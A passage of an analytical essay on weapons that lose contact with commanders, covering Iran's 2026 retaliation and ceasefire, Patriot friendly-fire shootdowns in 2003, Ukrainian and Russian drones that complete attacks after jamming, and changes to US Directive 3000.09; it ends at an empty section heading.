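The firing stopped soon afterwards. The Emirates and Kuwait reported no Iranian attacks on 9 April, according to Arab News' *UAE and Kuwait report no Iranian drone or missile attacks on Thursday* (2026). Units that were each waiting for news would probably have stopped at different times over several days. A fairly clean halt within about a day suggests that most units received an order to stop and obeyed it.

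The ceasefire also held after its worst early test. On 4 May, after Trump announced an operation to guide stranded ships through Hormuz, Iran exchanged fire with American forces and launched missiles and drones at the Emirates. Relative calm had returned by the next morning, according to Bloomberg Government's *US-Iran Ceasefire Holds After Hormuz Clashes and UAE Strikes* (2026). The quick return to calm suggests that Iran's leaders had control of their forces, though they were willing to use them.

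By April, however, the generals had had more than five weeks to replace commanders and restore contact. A ceasefire on 1 March, when Araghchi was calling the units isolated, would have been a much harder test of whether they would obey an order to stop. Even in late April, a Pakistani official involved in the peace talks told Reuters that Tehran sometimes took two or three days to reply to a message. Leaders who take that long to agree can delay an order to stop even when every unit is ready to obey it.

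### The targeting principles of August

The ceasefire had broken down by 26 August, when Brigadier General Mohammad Akraminia, spokesman for the regular army, set out the principles of what he called a new, offensive doctrine. As the Institute for the Study of War summarises them, Iran will respond rapidly, answer a single strike with several, strike American forces pre-emptively and widen the area of the war, including to energy hubs and undersea internet cables. As an example of the first principle, Akraminia said that Iran had responded "within two hours" in February.

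Advance instructions suit a rapid response but suit the other principles badly. If three provincial commands learned of the same American strike and each fired three missiles at different targets, Iran would have answered one strike with nine missiles without anyone having chosen that number. Advance instructions suit pre-emption even less, because an isolated officer would have to judge from local evidence that an attack was coming. General LeMay proposed to do this in 1957, and Eisenhower's rules forbade it.

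Akraminia did not say who would have the authority to apply these principles, and as the army's spokesman, he does not speak for the Guards. Iran's reorganisation that month points toward more central control. On 10 August Mojtaba Khamenei ordered the General Staff to complete its merger with the wartime headquarters, probably so that commanders could coordinate better and decide faster. *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (Keath and Rising, 2026) describes a leadership that hardliners had come to dominate. The new leaders may keep the provincial commands as a backup, but they have clearly not concluded that units fight best without central direction.

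### What would be different with machines

Iran delegated authority to human officers, who decided whether to fire and at what, even when the weapon was a drone that then flew to its target by itself. The war is therefore weak evidence about how autonomous weapons would behave, although some of its problems would arise with any force that follows instructions written in advance.

Duqm was most likely attacked because the units' advance instructions covered ports used by the US Navy. Software with the same instructions would also have had Duqm on its list, and accurate sensors would only have confirmed that it had reached the right port. Stopping a machine that has lost its link would also be difficult. Designers would have to give its authority to attack an expiry time or require a fresh signal before each attack, and an enemy could jam that signal.

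Officers who lose contact can still learn that a war has ended by listening to a public broadcast, as the Soviet submarine crews did in 1962, or by sending someone to the next base. They can also hesitate over an order that no longer makes sense. But some Iranian commanders and soldiers reportedly stopped coming to their bases for fear of air strikes, which software would not do. A government that wants retaliation to be certain might see that as an advantage of automation.

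The failure of Pezeshkian's order is the part of this case that applies least to automatic systems. The generals had their own view of the war and the standing to ignore a president. A machine would accept a stop command from whoever held the right codes, but that would help a president only if the generals did not hold the codes themselves.

Iran's commanders also differed in skill and temperament, so if one officer misread a vague instruction, the others would not necessarily make the same mistake. If all 31 commands had run the same software on the same target list, an error in the software or the list could have sent drones to Duqm from every province within range.

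## Patriot batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, its army had for years relied on the Patriot's software for much of the decision to fire at incoming missiles. During the invasion, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The battery that hit the Tornado had only a makeshift link to its headquarters. British and American investigators examined both losses, so the evidence is much better than it is for Iran's units or the Soviet bunker.

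### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot radar detects an object and follows it, which produces a track. The battery's computer compares the track's flight path and other features with stored rules for each class of target. One class is the anti-radiation missile, which threatens the battery directly because it homes in on radar transmissions. The battery also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), sending the object a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. A correct reply marks a friend, but silence can mean either an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

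The software then works out which tracks are hostile and in what order to engage them. According to the Army manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the system waits for an operator's command to fire when in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires by itself unless an operator overrides it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, notes in *Patriot Wars* that operators can also abort a missile in flight. By the usual definitions, a Patriot in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

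Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to work at the edge of space, where far fewer objects could be mistaken for a warhead than in the lower air that Patriot defends. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not direct each step of such an interception in time. Hawley thinks the Army left the war far too confident in it.

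### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and was at nearly 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on its screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew checked for an IFF reply, got none and launched. The pilot and navigator died instantly. This account is from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry.

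The computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its rules were too broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending toward the base matched them. The board thought rules based on the known threat from Iraq would have been much tighter.

The missing IFF reply completed the match. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a kind of power failure that might not show up in the cockpit. The crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying home without IFF.

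The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it lacked its normal links, not that the software was acting alone. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The crew therefore could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board judged that with a better picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

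The poor link may have weakened the IFF check too. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board suspected that the missing connections had made them harder to obtain, and counted this as a contributory factor. But if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the right codes would have made no difference.

The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missile attack, but its rules of engagement also let it fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Better discipline would not have fixed the weakness in the rules.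 In practice, they allowed the crew to fire at anything the computer labelled an anti-radiation missile, including a mislabelled friendly aircraft.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British board. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds for the same engagement. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as first detection and final classification. Either way, the crew had little time to consult headquarters through another unit's radio, but they may have had time to wait. The board found that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

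The British summary states that the crew launched the missile but does not name the engagement mode, so it is unclear whether an operator gave the command or only failed to stop the system from firing.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired again, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

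On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, found no missile, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White. His father, an Air Force veteran who had flown in combat in Vietnam, did not hold the operators personally responsible, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database.

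The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence looked much clearer afterwards.

This time the link between battery and headquarters worked, and headquarters used it to send the order that caused the launch. Commanders had added the standby rule to involve a person in the decision to fire again. But readying a launcher in effect approved any target the computer had selected, and the person who gave the order did not realise that.

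### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage.

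Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, in a region with about 60 Patriot fire units. The board pointed out that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill somebody.

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But American units carried out only 11 engagements in the war, so 2 in 11, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The share was this high because Patriot, which was designed for a heavy missile attack, faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the batteries had engaged them all with the same rate of error per friendly flight, the share would have been 2 in 902, or about 0.2 percent, even if the software were no more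 accurate.

The board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, the air-defence systems of the different services did not share and match their tracks as planners had assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Third, the operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

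In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

### Why crews believed the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was worried about the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its record justifies.

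Hawley traces the bias to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training did not include this information. Crews practised set routines and learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its own board of inquiry concluded that the crews had too little training for such a deadly weapon.

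In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had also weakened some of its officers' skills in tracking everything else in the air. FlightGlobal described the operators who shot down the Tornado as newly trained. The British board considered them fully trained, but found that their training covered generic threats and gave them too little practice at spotting false alarms.

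An operator's veto is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its mode setting.

The Army changed its training after 2003, and instructors began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. But similar mistakes recurred in a major software test in 2006. In 2013, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

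### What a battery loses with its link

A battery with a working communications link can check a track against its own radar, the IFF reply and reports from other units. If the radar software misclassifies an aircraft whose transponder has failed, only the reports can correct the error. For example, a controller who has followed a Tornado throughout its return flight can identify it without an IFF reply. A battery that loses its link stops receiving these reports, but its classifier keeps producing labels that look as certain as before.

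The self-defence rule of 2003 was a standing one, so the missing communications equipment did not formally widen the crew's authority to fire. But it left them with little chance of hearing an objection before they fired. If a unit's instructions treated silence from headquarters as the trigger condition, losing contact would formally widen its authority too. The unit would gain permission to fire just as it lost the information most likely to reveal a mistake. The instructions could require stronger evidence once the link is gone, but an enemy could then slow the defence by jamming the link.

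Crews may not know that the systems they use to identify friendly aircraft have failed. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg*, in the Red Sea, fired at two F/A-18s returning to their carrier. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking the carrier group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been faulty for weeks. The Navy's inquiry blamed, among other things, a "false belief" that both systems were working.

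Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Navy later found that the IFF problem was partly in software and also affected other ships, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Unlike the Tornado inquiry, this one blamed the ship's captain, whose decision to fire it judged "neither responsible nor prudent".

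The Iran war of 2026 has so far added little to this evidence. On 2 March Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said the cause was under investigation and did not mention automation or failed links. According to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired all three missiles. If they are right, no ground battery was involved.

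On 4 December an American F-16 crashed in the Middle East after another American aircraft fired on it. The military attributes the crash to "incorrect targeting" and is still investigating (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

### When there is no time to ask

The argument for automatic modes is that people cannot deal with missiles one by one in a saturation attack, when an enemy fires a large number at once. Suppose 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to check and approve each shot. The operator can approve six shots, so the battery doesn't fire at the other 14 missiles. In automatic mode, it could engage as many as its radar and launchers allow. American policy on autonomous weapons exempts supervised defences against such attacks from its special senior review.

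Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts this argument. He warns that operators who trust the automation too little can also cause a defence to fail, by holding the automation back when it needs to act. The Defense Science Board likewise considered a largely automatic protocol necessary against heavy missile attacks, but objected to its use in 2003 because Iraq never mounted such an attack.

A battery could keep the automatic mode off until many missiles appear. The crew would then have to recognise the attack and change modes within seconds, and the F/A-18 case showed how easily people lose track of which mode is on. Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles protects aircraft only if the computer never misidentifies something else as a ballistic missile. The batteries had that restriction on 2 April, but it failed because of a false missile track.

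After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific shot. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was not tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. A battery that obeyed them after losing its link could not fire even at a real missile.

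## Ukrainian and Russian drones that finish an attack after jamming

In Ukraine, the link that fails most often is the one between a pilot and a small explosive drone. Unlike the Patriot batteries of 2003, these drones have no crew to decide what to do next. Both armies now fit them with software that completes the attack when the link is lost, and Russia also flies some that choose their own targets.

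### How jamming breaks the link

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. One radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and another carries the video back. The pilot cannot aim without the video, and Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, considers the video link the more vulnerable of the two for both sides.

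Jamming gets worse as the drone approaches its target, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If a pilot is 5 kilometres from a truck that carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, the drone receives both signals equally strongly halfway there. At 100 metres from the truck, the drone receives the jammer's signal about 2,400 times more strongly than the pilot's. Hills and trees may also block the pilot's signal as the drone dives.

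If commands stop arriving for a set time, a drone's flight software treats the link as lost. Hobby drones then typically land, fly home or cut their motors. These responses are sensible in peacetime, but on an attack drone they would let any jammer stop the attack. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, came away disillusioned, partly because jamming affected the drones so badly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) quotes his account and argues that onboard guidance has since largely solved the problem.

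### Keeping the link or doing without it

The simplest remedy for jamming is to change frequency. Many control links hop between channels in a pattern that the transmitter and receiver share. A jammer can cover the whole band with noise, but this leaves less power for each channel. Schwennesen finds that Russian forces are much better at this kind of jamming than at sending false commands, and that Ukrainian teams have kept their drones flying by exploiting gaps in the jamming.

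Some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them instead of by radio. The pilot keeps a clear picture and can call off the attack until the last moment, but the cable can snag and its spool adds weight. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Russia was the first to use these drones on a large scale. In 2025, Russia also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. It relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026.

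Cables and relays keep a person in contact with the drone, but Ukraine has put more effort into software that lets it operate without contact. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russia and Ukraine have increasingly worked on machine vision since at least mid-2023. Ukraine wanted it because drones were losing their signal before reaching their targets.

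### One attack in twenty seconds

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that a reporter watched in a field outside Kyiv. The drone was made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. Once the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The system is designed to take over for the last 500 metres.

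At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, those 500 metres take 20 seconds. In a real attack they might go as follows.

The pilot puts a marker on a truck, and the onboard computer stores that part of the image. In each new camera frame, the computer searches for the area that best matches the stored image. If the match is left of centre, the drone steers left. The computer keeps updating the stored image as the truck turns and appears larger.

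Jamming cuts both links after eight seconds, with 300 metres to go. The pilot's screen fills with noise, but the drone keeps flying toward the truck because the tracker needs only the drone's own camera. It hits the truck twelve seconds later. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Russian interception of a Ukrainian drone's video, which shows the drone locking on and continuing after it loses its signal.

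The pilot decided to attack this truck but could no longer change that decision during those twelve seconds, even if the crew climbed out with their hands up. A tracker can also make mistakes. If the truck passes behind trees, the best match in the next frame may be a different vehicle.

### When software chooses the truck

Suppose the link fails 2 kilometres out, before the pilot has marked anything. The drone's software has been trained on combat footage to recognise classes of object, such as trucks and tanks. It scores one object 0.91 for "truck" and another 0.55. It is set to attack any truck scoring above 0.8, so it locks on to the first object, and the rest of the flight is the same as before.

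The planner decided to attack trucks in that area, and engineers chose the training images and perhaps the 0.8 threshold. The software then applied those choices to a truck that none of them had seen, so nobody decided to destroy this particular truck. This one change turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, although the airframe, camera and explosive may be identical.

Recognition software takes over the decision to fire only if the drone may attack without a reply from its pilot. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes a video from a Ukrainian Hornet drone in which a red square marks a potential target. If the drone waits for a pilot to confirm the target, a person still decides whether to fire, though a hurried pilot may accept the square as readily as Patriot crews accepted their computer's labels.

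That permission also lengthens the time in which nobody can intervene, which was twelve seconds in the tracking example. Russia's V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence says chooses its own targets, can fly for up to an hour at 60 kilometres per hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small fixed-wing Russian drones, called Molniyas, flew toward a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded against the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that Russian operators had chosen the petrol station and that the drone's software had then picked its final target, most likely propane tanks.

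Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that made the case widely known. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none transmitted radio signals. In wreckage from the attacks, investigators found small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Their data was unencrypted, so investigators could see the stored terrain images and the code for the types of object the software was trained to attack.

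This is good evidence that Russia sent drones to find targets without a pilot. It is less conclusive about the drone that killed the three people, because the published photographs show the wreckage of two other drones and the technical analysis came from Ukrainian officials and experts. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

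The recognition software may have worked as intended. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. If so, the immediate cause was poor steering, though people had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city. A pilot with a working video feed might have seen the building in time. Nobody could have called this drone back because it had no receiver.

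It also had no link that jamming could break, so the authority to attack took effect at launch. If it had had a pilot, losing contact with them would at least have been a condition for that authority to take effect, like the dead telephone lines in Eisenhower's instructions.

### How common each kind is

Automatic tracking of a target that a pilot has selected went from rare to routine in about two years. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. That was about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. Axe dates the large-scale use of AI targeting on short-range FPVs to 2025. In spring 2026, AI targeting spread to larger drones that attack Russian supply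 convoys far behind the front.

Ukraine's defence ministry gives more dramatic figures, but they are hard to interpret. In August 2026 it counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and over 200 companies making AI-powered drones, according to UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*. It wants every drone at the front to have the technology. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports that in September the ministry announced a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes since the start of the year. Without a starting number, that could mean a rise to a thousand strikes or to a hundred thousand.

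Drones that choose their own targets remain much rarer. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that people still flew Ukraine's drones manually until the final approach. Semafor's brief item *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to choose targets when jammed, and also mentioned British officials' interest in relaxing human control. Both reports may be right, because a drone that is able to choose a target may not have permission to attack it.

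The clearest combat evidence concerns Russian drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says Ukrainian specialists found that captured V2U drones lacked the parts needed for operator control. The drones also seemed to coordinate in groups by recognising each other's markings. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports V2U attacks on petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, two months before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

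Ukraine is moving the same way. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said that its forces were testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently. Accounts differ on who selects the target for the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that a human selects the target and the drone can do the rest. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), citing a Ukrainian brigade, says that the AI helps pick out a target from a database and that the drone can work with or without a pilot. The same model may well offer both modes, in which case a list of equipment would not show how often software makes the decision.

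### Hit rates and prices

CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. It also reported that one or two drones could often do a job that had taken eight or nine. The two findings are roughly consistent, since an army needs nearly seven drones per hit on average at a 15 percent success rate and 1.3 at 75 percent.

These are estimates from people who use or sell the drones, and no controlled trial supports them. Ukrainian forces also counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success. The Fourth Law, which makes the TFL-1 tracking module, claims that it improves hit rates by two to five times, but Transformer lists lower accuracy than skilled humans among the limits of such weapons. Skilled pilots may still aim better than the software when they have a clear picture, but the software does far better when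 they lose the video.

In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a drone pilot with the call sign Mex described a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. Mex said the team could not have hit it without the additional guidance.

The ministry's trials in September 2026 were closer to a proper test. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The trials tested tracking well, but not whether a drone can tell a Russian vehicle from a Ukrainian one.

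The Fourth Law says its module costs from $150 and adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone, which implies a drone costing $750 to $1,500. At the midpoints of the CSIS hit-rate ranges, a $750 drone without the module hits 15 percent of the time and costs $5,000 per hit, while a $900 drone with it hits 75 percent of the time and costs $1,200 per hit. The module pays for itself once it raises the hit rate from 15 to 18 percent, so it can be worth buying even if the claimed improvement is greatly exaggerated. Price is a bigger obstacle for the cheapest FPVs, which cost about $400, than for the larger Hornet, which costs $6,000.

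### Why commanders want more autonomy

Jamming explains very well why automatic tracking has spread. It explains less well why armies are moving toward letting drones choose targets, because cables and relays can also defeat jamming while leaving that decision with a pilot. Other pressures also push armies in that direction.

One reason to use drones that need no contact after launch is the danger to pilots. A radio link can reveal where its operator is, and Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, hunts Ukrainian drone teams. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. Automatic target tracking helps only a little, since the pilot must still stay in contact long enough to mark the target. If the drone needs no contact after launch, its crew can leave at once.

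Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Fedorov said on taking office that 200,000 troops were absent without leave, and The Cipher Brief puts front-line units at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. Ukrainian companies are working on ways for one person to control many drones, according to Focus.ua's *Тотальная война дронов*. A person controlling a hundred drones cannot examine every target, even if every link works.

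Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist, told an interviewer that jamming would eventually cover all of Russia and make satellite navigation impossible for Ukraine's long-range drones. He said the drones would then have to navigate by camera, and an operator could tell one to fly in a certain direction and look for the first warehouse.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that Ukraine loses if Russia lets machines decide in microseconds while Ukraine waits minutes or hours for people. He has a commercial interest in this argument, which is strongest for defence against fast attacks. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, for example, is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot. The argument is weaker for strikes on trucks on supply roads, which rarely require a decision in microseconds.

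Armies in Ukraine have given machines more authority because individual weapons lose their control links and pilots die, not because headquarters have been lost. Commanders are usually still in touch with their units.

### What holds them back

The main obstacle is that recognising a truck doesn't establish whose it is. Russia and Ukraine use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and soldiers capture and reuse the enemy's. A camera has no equivalent of the coded radio query that Patriot batteries send to aircraft, and even that query failed in 2003. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone's error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians, and expected operators to remain necessary for years.

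CSIS also reported trouble with bad weather, camouflage and fast-moving targets. It found that recognition software could detect some decoys that fool people, but developers had to keep retraining it as the enemy changed its methods.

Designers can limit the damage from such errors by confining a drone's search to a small area far from friendly troops, making its authority to attack expire after a few minutes, or having it disarm its warhead if it finds no target. Each limit also makes it easier for a real target to escape. Confining the search to a small area works best where the front is stable and civilians have left. It would have done little to protect the residents near the petrol station, because Russian operators had deliberately sent the drones there.

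Even people who depend on the technology lack trust in it. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in October that "humanity is losing control", according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. Ukraine's official position is that a person decides whether to use the technology. That would cover a pilot who marks a truck, but it could also cover a planner who launches a drone to look for one.

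### A war that hides the risk

No public evidence shows that a drone continuing its attack after losing its control link has widened this war. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) thought the attack in Zaporizhzhia had crossed a dangerous threshold. But Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for more than four years, and the deaths did not visibly change what either government was prepared to do.

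The war is a poor test of the danger, however, because both governments have already authorised attacks on each other's vehicles. A drone that picks the wrong truck near the front will often hit something its army wanted to destroy anyway. A mistake would matter more where the targets are less clear. For example, Ukraine uses drones against the shadow fleet, the tankers that carry Russian oil despite sanctions. A drone allowed to attack anything that looked like a tanker could hit a neutral country's ship.

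People stayed closely involved in the strike with the greatest potential for escalation. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones that its agents had reportedly smuggled close by in trucks. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that the attack destroyed or damaged up to 41 aircraft, including some of Russia's most advanced bombers. The drones could continue after losing their signal, but operators still selected the final groups of targets on their screens, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so a deliberate attack on such bombers need not start a nuclear war, but the case is little guide to how Moscow would react if software had chosen the targets.

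In a crisis before any shooting, jamming is an attractive way to warn an opponent because it kills nobody. A drone that can only track a target marked by its pilot is fairly safe then, since no pilot will mark one without permission to attack. But if a drone may choose a ship for itself once its link fails, jamming triggers the attack. The escalation would be inadvertent for the government that did the jamming and accidental for the drone's owners, unless they meant their advance permission to apply before a war began.

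## American rules on what a weapon may do after losing its link

From 2012 to 2023, a sentence in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, set the rule for armed drones that lose contact with their operators. The original version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon would not select and engage any target, or any specific group of targets, that an authorised operator had not already selected. A jammed drone could still finish the attack its operator had chosen.

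The Department of Defense kept this sentence when it made administrative changes to the directive in 2017. The department's next version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 without it. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, describes the core of the directive as unchanged. The rules on who must approve an autonomous weapon are broadly the same, but the new text gives engineers much less definite instructions about lost links.

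### From a fixed rule to a review

The 2012 sentence set a condition for sending a weapon through the ordinary approval process. A weapon that did not meet the condition could still enter service if the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

The 2023 version keeps the double approval, with a slightly different set of officials, for any weapon that has an autonomous mode, though some defensive and non-lethal systems are exempt. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids this senior review only if the Pentagon doesn't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. A drone that looks for new targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it needs review. Before approving a weapon for fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that realistic tests have covered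 enemy countermeasures and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

The two versions differ more over unintended behaviour, such as a drone's tracker switching to the wrong vehicle after the link fails. The 2012 sentence required designers to prevent this. The 2023 text treats it as a failure, a category that includes the effects of jamming, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It defines minimising as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Designers must now weigh the risk against the mission instead of meeting a fixed requirement.

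Both versions require a weapon to complete its attack within a time that fits the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or get further input from an operator. The 2023 version is stricter in two other respects, because it adds limits on the geographic area and on other conditions. A drone without a link cannot get that input, so it has to stop when it reaches any of these limits. Until then, the limits do not prevent it from attacking the wrong target inside the permitted area.

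The 2023 version also defines a "specific target group", which the 2012 version left undefined. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, but not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. An operator therefore cannot select "every tank of this model" and still call the drone semi-autonomous. The definition explicitly excludes broad classes such as "any armored vehicle", although Just Security treats this exclusion as something the Pentagon's examples only suggest.

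### One jammed drone under both texts

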